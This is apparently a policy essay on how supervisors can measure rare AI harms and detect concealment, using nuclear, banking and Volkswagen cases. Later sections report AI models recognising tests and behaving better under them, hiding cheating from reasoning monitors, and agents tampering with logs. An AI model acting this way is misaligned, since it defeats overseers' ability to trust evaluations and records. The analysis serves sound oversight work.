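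## What can outcome data show about harms that are rare or slow to appear?

Even if a developer searched its logs perfectly and reported everything it found, most of the counts its supervisor received would be small, and the counts for the worst harms would, with luck, be zero.

### What a clean record proves

Imagine that a catastrophe has the same chance, *p*, of happening in every year that a developer operates, and that the years are independent. The chance of *n* years without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible, statisticians usually set this chance to 5%:

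(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small values of *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

At any higher rate, a record with no such events would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), because surgeons may not yet have seen the worst complication of an operation they perform. The rule works well for more than 30 cases.

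If five developers each operated for ten years without a catastrophe, they would have 50 clean developer-years between them. The upper bound is 3 ÷ 50, or about 6% a year for each developer (5.8% without the approximation). For at least one catastrophe among the five in a given year, it is

1 − (1 − 0.058)⁵ ≈ 0.26

so ten quiet years would be compatible with a one-in-four chance of catastrophe in the eleventh.

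Even this overstates how reassuring the record is, because the models of ten years ago could do far less than today's. If only the last two years are relevant, the five developers have ten clean developer-years. That is too few for the shortcut, but the exact formula gives upper bounds of 26% a year for each developer and 78% for at least one of the five, which are so high that they are of little use to a supervisor.

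Software engineers met this problem long before frontier AI. Airliner equipment often had to have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours, and Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked whether anyone could show that complex software was that reliable. They considered an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate and then sees the software run for a time *t₀* without failing. This observer should put the chance that it runs for a further time *t* at

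*t₀* ÷ (*t₀* + *t*)

When the future period *t* is as long as the failure-free period already observed, *t₀*, the chance of no failure is one half. A billion hours without failure, or about 114,000 years, would therefore justify only even odds of another billion.

The same formula gives a best estimate for the five developers. After 50 developer-years without a catastrophe, the chance of getting through the next five without one is 50 ÷ 55, or about 91%, which leaves a 9% chance of a catastrophe next year. Another common way of representing ignorance gives about 5%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such methods can give conflicting advice, and that using the upper bound in later calculations to be cautious can backfire. A supervisor who used the 26% upper bound to decide whether to delay a model would be treating the worst plausible case as the expected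 one. It is better to state an estimate openly, with its evidence and uncertainty.

Most of that evidence has to come from somewhere other than the clean record. Littlewood and Strigini considered other sources and found each one weak. One is the developer's past success. If a developer has released ten models safely and we know nothing else, their formula gives a chance of (10 + 1) ÷ (10 + 2), or 92%, that the eleventh is safe. That assumes the eleventh model resembles the first ten, and there is no accepted measure of how similar two pieces of software are. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse it might be than the old one.

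Wide use partly makes up for the rarity of some failures. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large computer systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Such a fault would almost never show up in one copy, but across 10,000 copies it would cause an error about twice a year. A model with millions of users will therefore soon display many of its unusual failures. Internal models have fewer users, so they benefit much less from this effect. Wide use also helps much less with failures that depend on rare circumstances outside the model, such as a skilled attacker choosing to use it.

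Engineers usually avoid depending on software that has to be almost perfect. British nuclear guidelines of the time told assessors never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so a dangerous plant needed separate protection. Regulators can similarly ask what else would prevent the harm if an AI model's own safeguards failed.

### Small counts hide large changes

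Less severe incidents do happen, so a supervisor can count them, but the counts vary a lot by chance. Suppose a developer averages two serious incidents a year and the supervisor investigates if there are six or more. If incidents occur independently, the yearly count follows a Poisson distribution, and a developer whose true rate stays at two will trigger an investigation in only 1.7% of years.

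Now suppose the true rate doubles to four. The chance of six or more incidents in a year is

1 − e⁻⁴ × (1 + 4 + 4²/2! + 4³/3! + 4⁴/4! + 4⁵/5!) ≈ 0.21

so the alarm probably won't sound. On average, it would take between four and five years to sound, and by then the developer would have replaced its models many times.

Lowering the threshold to four incidents raises the chance of noticing the change to 57%, but it also produces a false alarm in one year out of seven. That might be acceptable if the regulator responds with a phone call, but not if it responds by banning new releases.

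Combining data from several developers works better if they all face the same problem. Five developers with two incidents a year each would have ten in total, and an alarm set at 18 incidents would have a false alarm rate of 1.4%. If the incident rate doubled at all five, this alarm would sound about 70% of the time. If it doubled at only one, the total would rise from ten to twelve, and the supervisor probably wouldn't notice.

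### Harms that appear after the model has gone

Some harms take so long to appear that even a large number of them leaves no early trace. For example, a model may write code with a security flaw that attackers don't find until the following year. Suppose that such harms take 12 months on average to appear, and that a hidden harm is equally likely to surface in any month. The delay then follows an exponential distribution, and the share of harms visible after *T* months is

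1 − e^(−*T*/12)

If the developer replaces the model after two months, about 15% of the harms from its first day of use are visible by then. Harms from later use have had less time to appear. When people use the model evenly over the period, the average share is

1 − (12 ÷ *T*) × (1 − e^(−*T*/12))

or about 8% after two months.

Two months is a short time for a model to be in use, but in 2026 the leading developers often released a new version within a few months of the last. The table shows how much a longer period of use would help.

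| Model replaced after | Visible harms from first-day use | Visible harms from use spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 15% | 8% |
| 4 months | 28% | 15% |
| 6 months | 39% | 21% |
| 12 months | 63% | 37% |

Suppose two months of evenly spread use will eventually cause 12 harms. When the company replaces the model, there is a 37% chance that none of them has appeared. If none has, the company might honestly say the model has a perfect record and cite it to argue for giving the successor more freedom.

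Waiting for better data would be impractical. It would take almost 28 months for 90% of the harms from a model's first day of use to appear, and a developer that replaces its model every two months would have done so 13 times by then. The 12-month average delay is an assumption, and some harms appear within hours. But a supervisor could estimate the real delay if every incident report gave the version of the model responsible, the date of use and the date somebody discovered the harm. The developer would have to continue collecting reports, and keep the logs needed to investigate them, long after it withdrew the model.

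### Precursors

A supervisor can learn about disasters before they happen by studying precursors, which are events that did little or no harm but could have led to severe harm if other things had also gone wrong. In 1978, an expert committee recommended that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) analyse such events at nuclear plants. The NRC set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme after the Three Mile Island accident the following year.

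NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains the method. Plants must report certain faults and unexpected events to the NRC. A contractor screens these reports for serious signs, such as loss of outside electricity or failure of a safety system, and drops about 85% of the reports. In 2024 it dropped 141 of 165 and left 24 for analysis, according to NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025).

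An analyst then enters each remaining event into a computer model of the plant. If the event disrupted the plant, such as by causing an emergency shutdown, the analyst calculates the chance that the remaining safeguards would have failed and the core would have been damaged. If equipment was broken but caused no such disruption, the analyst calculates how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted. With some exceptions, an event counts as a precursor if the result is at least 1 in 1,000,000. If the result is at least 1 in 1,000, the event is a "significant" precursor, and the NRC reports it to Congress.

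Each of the NRC's coloured inspection findings covers a single failure by the company. The precursor programme includes everything that was wrong at the time, even if nobody was to blame, as when a pump was out of service for routine maintenance, so it gives a better measure of how close a plant came to an accident.

Adding up the probabilities of precursors, instead of counting them, also keeps many trivial events from outweighing a serious one. Ten precursors at 1 in 100,000 add up to 1 in 10,000. A single precursor at 1 in 1,000 is ten times as important as those ten together, but a simple count would treat it as one event out of eleven.

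Here is how the method might work for AI. Suppose an agent steals a password and leaves its test environment, but an alarm stops it before it does any damage. Severe harm would have required the alarm to fail (say 1 in 10), the staff on duty to miss the problem (1 in 5) and the agent to reach a system that controls something dangerous (1 in 50). The chance of all three is

0.1 × 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.0004

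or 1 in 2,500.

I invented these figures, and a real analyst would have trouble finding real ones, because AI safeguards change every few months, whereas the NRC has decades of records on how often pumps fail. Multiplying the chances is also risky because safeguards may not fail independently. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which separate teams wrote their own versions of the same program, in the hope that their mistakes would differ. The versions failed together more often than independent ones would have, partly because the same inputs were difficult for every team. Two monitors built on similar AI models could easily miss the same misbehaviour. For now, supervisors might do better to record which safeguards failed, which one finally worked and whether anyone had planned for it to do so.

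Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and others in American aviation have been able to report less serious mistakes, including their own, to NASA in confidence. NASA removes their names and shares the lessons. It has no power to punish them, and the Federal Aviation Administration, which does, generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover accidents or crimes. An AI supervisor could copy this by letting a separate body receive reports from engineers, who might otherwise worry about getting their employer fined.

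The public AI Incident Database had more than 2,000 reports by 2024. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues point out in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) that it covers actual harm from deployed systems and leaves out near misses. They propose that developers report near misses to governments, independent experts and one another. Only developers that contribute would receive the others' reports, which would give companies a reason to join.

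### Do small accidents predict large ones?

Many safety experts doubt that the number of minor accidents can predict disasters. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, an insurance company employee, claimed that for every major workplace injury there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents with no injury. Managers concluded that they could prevent disasters by reducing small accidents. But falls on slippery floors and refinery explosions have different causes. BP's refinery at Texas City had a low rate of ordinary workplace injuries before an explosion killed 15 people there in 2005. The low rate may even have done harm by reassuring managers.

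This is a good argument against counting every minor problem at an AI company. A model that gives rude answers isn't necessarily more likely to help someone build a weapon, and a developer could halve complaints about rudeness without making anyone safer.

That argument is much weaker against the NRC's method, which selects events because they are steps on a known path to core damage. The method counts a broken emergency generator but not an employee's twisted ankle. An AI agent that gets around a network restriction has similarly completed a step that it would need in a serious attack. The causes may still differ, since an agent trying to finish a task might stop where a malicious one would continue. But the restriction failed in both cases, and repairing it helps against either kind of agent.

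The method can't account for paths that nobody has thought of, and some known paths produce few precursors. For example, somebody who uses a model to plan a biological attack may ask a series of ordinary-looking questions, and the developer may never learn that there was a near miss.

### What changes a count besides danger

In the spring, a developer's agents work for 10 million hours and cause four incidents. In the autumn, they work for 40 million hours and cause eight. The number of incidents has doubled, but the rate has halved, from 0.4 to 0.2 per million hours. The rate shows whether the safeguards are improving, and the total shows how much harm other people may suffer. If a report gives only the number of incidents, the supervisor can't calculate the rate.

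Total agent hours can be a misleading denominator because an hour spent reading documents counts the same as an hour spent changing a company's security settings. A rise in the second kind of work could increase the danger without affecting the total, so supervisors should ask for separate figures for agents with powerful permissions.

Definitions can change too. If a company starts counting blocked attempts as incidents, its total will jump immediately. Companies will be more tempted to narrow the definition, because they could improve their record by reclassifying some incidents as "unexpected tool use". When a definition changes, the company should report figures under both the old and new definitions for at least a year.

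More reports can also mean that reporting has improved. Suppose the true number of incidents falls from 100 to 80, while the share that staff report rises from 10% to 30%. Reports rise from 10 to 24, and the supervisor may conclude that the company is becoming more dangerous.

A second source of data can help to separate the two explanations. Suppose that in one quarter staff report 20 incidents, automatic monitoring finds 30, and 12 appear on both lists. Staff therefore reported 12 of the 30 incidents that the monitoring found, or 40%. If they reported the same share of all incidents, the total is

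20 ÷ 0.4 = 50

The two lists contain 38 different incidents, so about 12 of an estimated 50 remain undiscovered. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way. The method assumes that the two sources are independent. If staff and monitors both tend to notice the obvious incidents, the true total is higher than 50.

### Davis-Besse

Resident inspectors at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio had plenty of data, and the plant's official indicators were good. But in March 2002, workers found that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving a hole the size of a pineapple. Only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick still held back the high-pressure cooling water. The lining wasn't designed to do that, and it had bulged and begun to crack. If it had burst and the backup systems had failed, the reactor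 core would probably have melted.

The acid came from the cooling water, which contains boric acid to help control the nuclear reaction. The water had leaked through cracks in tubes that pass through the lid. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) reports that the corrosion had gone unnoticed for at least four years. The NRC's preliminary estimate was that the plant could have run for another 2 to 13 months before the lid failed.

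The first sign was the leak. Until mid-1998, the plant lost about 0.06 gallons of cooling water a minute from unidentified sources. The rate then rose as high as 0.8, mostly because of a faulty valve. After the company, FirstEnergy, repaired the valve in 1999, the leak fell only to between 0.15 and 0.25 gallons, at least twice the old level. NRC inspectors knew this but didn't pursue it, because the legal limit was 1 gallon a minute. FirstEnergy later estimated that the crack beside the hole had leaked 0.025 gallons a minute, a fortieth of the limit.

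Boric acid also kept clogging the equipment that cooled the air around the reactor. Staff had seldom needed to clean it before 1998, but they cleaned it 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001. Filters on the radiation monitors, which normally lasted a month, clogged so often that the monitors stopped working hundreds of times. In 1999 the filters contained rust. FirstEnergy came to treat cleaning the coolers as routine maintenance, and NRC inspectors described the rust and clogging in their reports as a "distraction to plant personnel".

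A FirstEnergy official said that during a shutdown in 2000 he showed one of the two resident inspectors photographs of rust-coloured acid on the reactor's lid. The inspector didn't remember them, but told GAO that he wouldn't have considered them important at the time. The other inspector said he would have expected the company to clean the lid before restarting the reactor. The company recorded the cleaning as done, but it hadn't finished it.

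From April 2000, when the NRC introduced its colour ratings, until workers discovered the hole, Davis-Besse's performance indicators were all green, meaning they showed no problems. Because of these good ratings, the NRC inspected the plant less and discussed it less at regional meetings. The regional office was busy with other plants, and for much of this period it had no senior engineer assigned to Davis-Besse.

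The new rating system also limited inspectors' reports to problems of more than minor significance. Because the leak was below the legal limit, it no longer appeared in the reports, even though the reactor was still leaking.

All this stemmed from the mistaken theory that somebody would notice a leak before it badly corroded a reactor's lid. *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation* recounts that the industry reached this conclusion in 1993 and the NRC agreed. Only two similar cases had ever occurred, both in 1987. France took cracked tubes more seriously and required frequent inspections, and Japan replaced the lids it considered most at risk before any cracks appeared.

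In 2001, inspectors found dangerous cracks in tubes at a nuclear plant in South Carolina. The NRC asked similar plants to check their tubes by the end of the year, which meant shutting down. FirstEnergy, which ran the Davis-Besse plant, wanted to wait until spring. All six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked tubes, and the NRC drafted an order to close Davis-Besse. But the agency believed it needed direct proof of a leak, which only a shutdown could provide. The two sides agreed on a shutdown in mid-February 2002. GAO found that the NRC's risk estimate was flawed and too low, and that even this estimate was above the level the agency normally accepted.

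Under the five-step test, the problem left records, the company's staff noticed them, and much of the information reached the supervisor. But the inspectors failed to understand what it meant. When other officials finally suspected cracks, they hesitated to act.

The NRC's own task force concluded that the agency could have prevented the damage, according to *Lessons Learned Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*. The task force blamed the owner for neglecting safety and the NRC for failing to combine information it already had. Senior managers accepted all but two of the task force's 51 recommendations, according to NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*.

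But NRC (2004) complained that a draft of GAO's report lacked balance. The agency argued that it has to rely on companies for complete and accurate information, and that looking for early signs of declining safety in how a company is run would mean taking over its managers' job. The first point is fair, since the cleaning records were wrong. The second is less convincing, because an official can ask why staff have cleaned the same equipment 28 times without telling them how to run the plant.

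The NRC still relies on performance categories, and for 2025 it placed 5 of 95 operating reactors in the second of five (Davies, 2026, *NRC Annual Assessment Places 5 of 95 US Reactors in Second Performance Category For 2025*). These ratings are useful for deciding where to send extra inspectors, but a good rating is poor evidence that everything is well at a plant.

### Which outcomes should an AI supervisor measure?

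No single measure can do the job, so a supervisor should choose several and be clear about what each can support.

| Measure | What it can support | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harms | A loose upper limit on their rate | Too rare to show a trend |
| Precursors, with the safeguards that failed and held | Which safeguards to repair first | Misses unknown paths to disaster |
| Incidents per million hours of agent work | Whether common failures are becoming more or less frequent | Depends on definitions and reporting |
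| Share of planted misbehaviour that monitors miss | How well monitors catch the kinds tested | Real misbehaviour may look different |
| Time to notice and repair a failed safeguard | Whether the company responds faster than before | Leaves out failures that nobody noticed |
| Harms by model version and date of use | How long harms take to appear | Arrives too late to affect the original release |
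| Repeated faults and temporary fixes | Where to look for a deeper problem | Produces many false leads |

Planted misbehaviour gives the most reliable numbers, because the supervisor knows how many cases there were. If monitors catch all of 300 planted cases, the rule of three puts the share they miss at no more than about 1%. To show that they miss fewer than 1 in 10,000, they would have to catch all of 30,000 cases. A company can run that many automated tests, but 30,000 slight variations on one trick would be much weaker evidence than 30,000 varied cases.

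Data on how long a developer takes to repair safeguards is also useful because it accumulates quickly. A developer with two serious incidents a year may have 100 minor safeguard failures. If the typical repair time rises from two hours to two days, the supervisor can notice within a month and ask why.

Repeated faults are the least precise measure in the table, but they might have revealed the corrosion at Davis-Besse. The equivalent at an AI company could be an alert that staff keep silencing or a server they keep rebuilding. A supervisor could ask for the ten faults that staff fixed most often in the past quarter and the cause of each. If the company doesn't know a cause, the supervisor should ask it to find out, even when every official indicator is green.

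## What can a supervisor find when a company or a model hides it?

At Davis-Besse, almost everything the inspectors needed was available to them. Supervision is harder when someone has hidden the evidence, and how much harder depends on who hid it. A company may withhold what its managers know. Staff may keep bad news from their managers, so that the company gives officials wrong answers in good faith. Or an AI model may behave well in tests and differently in ordinary work, and perhaps nobody at the company will know.

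### What JPMorgan's supervisors weren't told

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers repay their debts. The bank's Chief Investment Office in London had built up positions so large that other traders nicknamed the man behind them the "London Whale". After a nine-month investigation, a US Senate subcommittee released a 300-page report. According to The Hill's *Senate report rips JPMorgan for skirting rules, disguising losses*, it put significant blame on both the bank and its supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC).

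The OCC had dozens of examiners at the bank, but the Senate inquiry found that they had heard almost nothing about this portfolio, which dated from 2006. In January 2012 the bank told them it planned to shrink the portfolio, but by the end of March the traders had roughly tripled it, to a face value of $157 billion. During those months the bank also left some of the unit's results out of its regular reports to the OCC.

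The examiners did have some warnings. In 2010 they had told the unit to document its investment decisions and limits more clearly, but they didn't check whether it had. In early 2012 the bank's routine reports showed that the unit had broken a limit on risk, and that a new model had then cut its measured risk by about half. The OCC didn't ask why. It also didn't notice that the unit's results were missing, although a simple list of the reports it expected would have shown this. Journalists reported the story in April, with help from traders at other firms. The bank's first explanations reassured the OCC, and a month later the bank announced a loss of about $2 billion.

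Some of the concealment took place inside the bank, where the London traders made losses look smaller by valuing their positions more favourably than the unit normally did. One of them kept a spreadsheet of the difference, which had reached $432 million by mid-March. Senior managers in New York who relied on the official figures could have answered the OCC honestly and still been wrong. JPMorgan later cut its first-quarter results by $660 million before tax.

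According to The Hill, the Senate report didn't accuse the bank or its executives of breaking the law. Later in 2013, JPMorgan paid about $920 million in penalties to American and British regulators.

### How Volkswagen's cars recognised a test

JPMorgan's supervisors could have learned more by reading what they already had. Volkswagen, by contrast, had designed its cars to give regulators false data.

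Cars sold in the United States must pass an emissions test in a laboratory, where they follow a published pattern of speeds on rollers. Volkswagen's engineers couldn't build a diesel engine that met the limits on nitrogen oxides and would also sell well, so they wrote software that recognised the test. According to the violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, the software used the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. It ran the emissions controls fully during a test and reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit.

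Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States, starting with the 2009 models. Manufacturers' checks on cars already in use didn't reveal the problem. Neither did those by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which tested only a few dozen vehicles a year in its laboratory.

The tests that exposed the cars were meant to show European legislators that diesel cars could be clean, not to find fraud. The International Council on Clean Transportation, the nonprofit behind them, expected cars sold in the United States to prove the point (Thiruvengadam, 2019). In 2013 it paid a team at West Virginia University to drive three of them with measuring equipment on board. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reported that one car emitted 15 to 35 times the limit on the road and another 5 to 20 times.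 Both had passed in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, generally stayed within the limit except on hilly rural roads.

This was strong evidence that something was wrong, but it didn't show what. Thompson and colleagues warned against drawing general conclusions from three cars. The California Air Resources Board, the state's air regulator, then asked Volkswagen increasingly specific questions and tested the cars itself. According to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, Volkswagen employees replied for more than 18 months with data and presentations that pointed to innocent technical faults. They also told regulators that a software update would reduce emissions, when it made the cars better at recognising a test.

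On 3 September 2015, Volkswagen admitted to cheating on diesel emissions tests, after regulators had refused to approve its 2016 diesel models without a proper explanation. Independent measurements had given the regulators evidence that the company couldn't convincingly explain, and the regulators' control over the next year's sales gave it a reason to confess. No AI regulator described so far has routine approval power of that kind.

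### When does concealment pay?

Suppose a company gains *G* by hiding something, and a regulator has a chance *p* of detecting and punishing it with a penalty *F*. Concealment doesn't pay if

*p* × *F* > *G*

For example, a developer with a turnover of €40 billion faces a maximum fine of 3% under the EU's AI Act, or €1.2 billion. If it can gain €300 million by hiding a failed safety test, perhaps because it can release a model earlier, the chance of punishment must be higher than

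€300 million ÷ €1.2 billion = 0.25

or 25%. That chance includes every step from discovery to the final court ruling. If a regulator discovers half of all such cases and wins a fine in half of those, it only just reaches 25%.

The calculation assumes that the company cares only about its average profit, estimates the chance correctly, pays the maximum fine at once and keeps the gain. Changing these assumptions makes a large difference:

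- If the typical fine is a third of the maximum, the chance must be above 75%.
- If the company pays the full fine five years later and values money now at 10% a year more than money later, the chance must be above about 40%.
- If the regulator also takes away the €300 million gain, 20% is enough.
- If the gain is more than €1.2 billion and the company keeps it, the fine can't deter the company even if punishment is certain.

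Lawsuits and lost customers would add to the penalty. But individuals within the company make the decision, and a manager may get a bonus this year for releasing a model on time and have left before the fine arrives. Penalties for individuals may therefore deter more than a larger fine on the company.

Volkswagen's case shows that a large penalty achieves little if nobody expects to pay it. The Justice Department lists settlements totalling $20 billion, or about $34,000 per car. But the engineers presumably expected regulators to keep running the test that the software recognised.

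Repeating that test would not have helped, because the cars would have passed every time. Unannounced and varied checks work better because the company can't prepare for all of them. If each check has an independent 5% chance of exposing the concealment, six of them have a

1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.26

or 26% chance, just enough in the example above. Six versions of the same check might add almost nothing to the first. A supervisor could read raw logs one month, interview engineers the next and later test a model on tasks the company hasn't seen. The EPA took a similar approach after the scandal. A week after it accused Volkswagen publicly, it told manufacturers that it might require additional tests to look for such software.

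### Employees as a source

Volkswagen's regulators might have saved years if one engineer had called them. The company's engineers disagreed about the software at a meeting before the first cars went on sale, and in 2012 some of them explained it to more senior staff. A company's employees can also tell a supervisor about problems that its leaders never heard about, such as the London traders' spreadsheet.

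The law gives whistleblowers some protection. California's SB 53 requires large developers to let staff who work on catastrophic risks report concerns anonymously inside the company. If such an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. In the EU, the AI Office's whistleblower tool accepts anonymous reports in any official EU language, and officials can use it to ask follow-up questions without learning who sent the report. Since August 2026, EU whistleblowing law has also protected people from retaliation for reporting breaches of the AI Act. An engineer in San Francisco can use the EU tool, but would probably have to rely on American law if fired.

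These protections mostly cover reports to the authorities or inside the company. An employee who talks to an outside evaluator may have much less protection, even though evaluators are often easier to approach and better able to understand the problem.

OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang around the start of October 2026. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of them had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during that investigation.

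In a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR. He said the company gave no details and put nothing in writing, and that talking to METR was his job. He believed he was really fired for warning for months that OpenAI was losing its ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. The researchers wrote in their letter to OpenAI's safety committees that he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

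OpenAI replied that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company also said that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation, but didn't explain how.

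In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz largely sides with the researchers, partly because of OpenAI's history. In 2024 the company fired another safety researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, for what it called leaking. Aschenbrenner said OpenAI told him he was fired partly for warning the board about poor security, according to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. Mowshowitz still accepts that OpenAI may have legal and ethical reasons not to publish its evidence.

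Outsiders can't tell who is right. A company needs to control who sees its secrets, and an employee can be right about safety and still break a reasonable rule. The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR. The company said it was still committed to bringing in outside evaluators, KJZZ reported.

The effect of the dismissals on other employees may matter more to a supervisor than whether OpenAI was right to make them. Wang wrote that the dismissals were a warning to everyone still at OpenAI that they could be next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups. Even if OpenAI had good reasons, its staff don't know them, so a cautious engineer may decide to say less. The researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside organisations. Employees could then follow the rules, and the company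 could show when somebody hadn't.

A supervisor could require a developer to report every dismissal of a safety researcher within a few days, with the reasons and evidence for it. Officials could then speak to the former employee in private and check whether the company had treated similar breaches the same way. They would need to find out whether the employee had known about a risk that the company hadn't reported, but they wouldn't need to decide the employment dispute.

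### Models that recognise a test

Volkswagen's engineers programmed their cars to recognise a test. An AI model can learn to do so without anybody intending it, because its training data includes a lot of text about AI testing and many tests look artificial. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness.

Models' suspicion that they are being tested has already made some tests hard to interpret. In January 2026 Apollo Research examined an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic reported when it released the model that Apollo saw no flagrant misbehaviour in preliminary tests, but that the model so often wrote that it was probably in a test that Apollo didn't think the results were much evidence either way. Models also mistake real situations for tests, as Claude Mythos 5 did when it treated a real company's computers as part of a simulation.

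A supervisor can use the rule of three to estimate how much evidence is lost when a model recognises tests. If a model misbehaves in none of 1,000 tests, and each test is a fair sample of its ordinary work, its rate of misbehaviour is probably below 3 in 1,000, or 0.3%. If the model recognises 90% of the tests and always behaves well in those, only the other 100 are informative, and the upper limit rises to 3%. If it recognises all of them, the tests set no upper limit.

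Nobody knows how often a particular model recognises that it is being tested. Researchers can count how often it writes that it is in a test, but it may recognise a test without writing so. Even when it recognises a test, it may not behave differently. To find out whether recognition affects behaviour, Anthropic suppressed internal signs of it in an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in 2025. The model then misbehaved somewhat more often in some of the tests, so at least part of its good behaviour seems to have depended on recognising them.

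Developers can make tests more realistic by building them from records of real work. This helps, but as models improve, they may start to recognise tests that they didn't recognise a few months earlier. So with every good result, a supervisor should ask for evidence of how often the model recognised that it was being tested.

### How far can people read a model's reasoning?

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. If a model plans to deceive someone, it may write the plan down, and an automated monitor can flag it. Reading this reasoning is one of the few ways to learn why a model did something.

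But a model's written reasoning can be incomplete. In 2025 Anthropic added hints about the right answer to test questions. When a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model mentioned the hint in its reasoning only about 25% of the time. Reasoning is probably more revealing on long, difficult tasks, because the model needs to write down intermediate steps to reach the answer.

Training can make a model's written reasoning less reliable as evidence of what it is doing. OpenAI found in 2025 that when it penalised a model for writing about cheating, the model kept cheating but wrote about it less. A monitor reading that reasoning could then report an improvement when the danger hadn't changed.

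An influential 2025 paper led by Korbak and Balesni called monitoring models' reasoning a "fragile" opportunity. By October 2026, they thought developers might be about to lose it. Balesni publicly supported a proposal that AI companies avoid "neuralese", in which a model reasons in unreadable numbers instead of words. Mowshowitz describes Korbak as one of the more outspoken people at OpenAI about how hard it had become to monitor GPT-6 Astra, then the company's newest model.

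Their warnings deserve weight because both men had seen OpenAI's systems from the inside. But the warnings aren't measurements, and both men were in a dispute with the company by the time they published their letter. OpenAI said it strongly agreed that it should preserve its ability to monitor its models. A supervisor could check whether it does by asking it to run the same monitoring tests on each new model and report the results before staff start using the model. The supervisor could also require developers to give notice before they train a model whose reasoning people can't read.

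### What an honest company can't answer

When the California regulator questioned Volkswagen, somebody at the company knew the answer. Persistent questions, a whistleblower or the threat of prison could in principle have revealed it. If a supervisor asks an AI developer whether its model behaves differently when nobody is testing it, every employee may honestly say no and be wrong.

Larger fines can't make a company disclose what it doesn't know. They might lead it to look harder for problems, or to avoid looking if it expects a penalty for whatever it finds. Asking a company about its incidents also won't reveal problems its staff haven't noticed, though a better search of the logs can help find them. But if a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, the test records may contain nothing unusual to find.

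A supervisor can usefully ask the company's staff what they would expect to see if the model behaved differently outside tests, and whether they have looked for it. If they would expect to see nothing, the company is only assuming that the model behaves the same way. The model may still be safe, but the supervisor shouldn't treat that assumption as a test result when deciding how much freedom to allow the model.

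### Checks that don't depend on the company's account

The road tests worked because the researchers could measure the exhaust without asking Volkswagen for anything. Supervisors of AI developers have some similar options, but each has a gap.

| Check | What it can reveal | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders test a released model | False claims about the model or its safeguards | Internal models, and behaviour that appears only outside tests |
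| Victims and other companies share their security records | Break-ins and misuse | Victims who never notice, and harm inside the developer |
| Cloud and electricity suppliers share their records | Large amounts of computing that the developer didn't report | What the computing was for |
| Employees report in confidence | Withheld information, and bad news that managers never heard | Anything that no employee knows |
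| Officials search raw logs without warning | Incidents the company left out | Actions that nobody logged, and altered logs |
| Officials test a model with access to its internal workings | Hidden abilities, and some signs that it recognises a test | Behaviour that present methods can't detect |

Victims are a limited source of evidence because they may not notice a break-in. Two of the three organisations that Anthropic warned in July 2026 hadn't noticed that its models had broken in. Suppliers' records are better for checking whether a developer has declared all its large training runs, but they may not exist for a developer that owns its data centres.

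The closest equivalent to a road test would be watching a model do ordinary work. For a released model, independent researchers can do some of this with volunteers who share their conversations. Outsiders can't watch an internal model without the company's help, so the supervisor would have to install its own recording system in advance. The system should copy its logs to storage that neither the company's staff nor its agents can change, since agents in the Hugging Face case tried to tamper with logs. The supervisor could then compare the model's behaviour in tests and on similar real tasks. If the model misbehaved in 2% of the real tasks and none of the tests, the supervisor would have a discrepancy to pursue, much as California's regulator did in 2014. If the two rates matched, the model might be equally safe in both settings, or it might have detected that the supervisor was recording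 its ordinary work too.

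## Does supervision reduce risk, and why does it fail?

A supervisor who finds that a model behaves worse in deployment than in tests still has to get the company to act on the finding. Supervision of AI developers is too new for anyone to know how often that makes a company safer. Bank supervision offers better evidence, because there are thousands of banks, they fail fairly often, and their supervisors keep detailed records.

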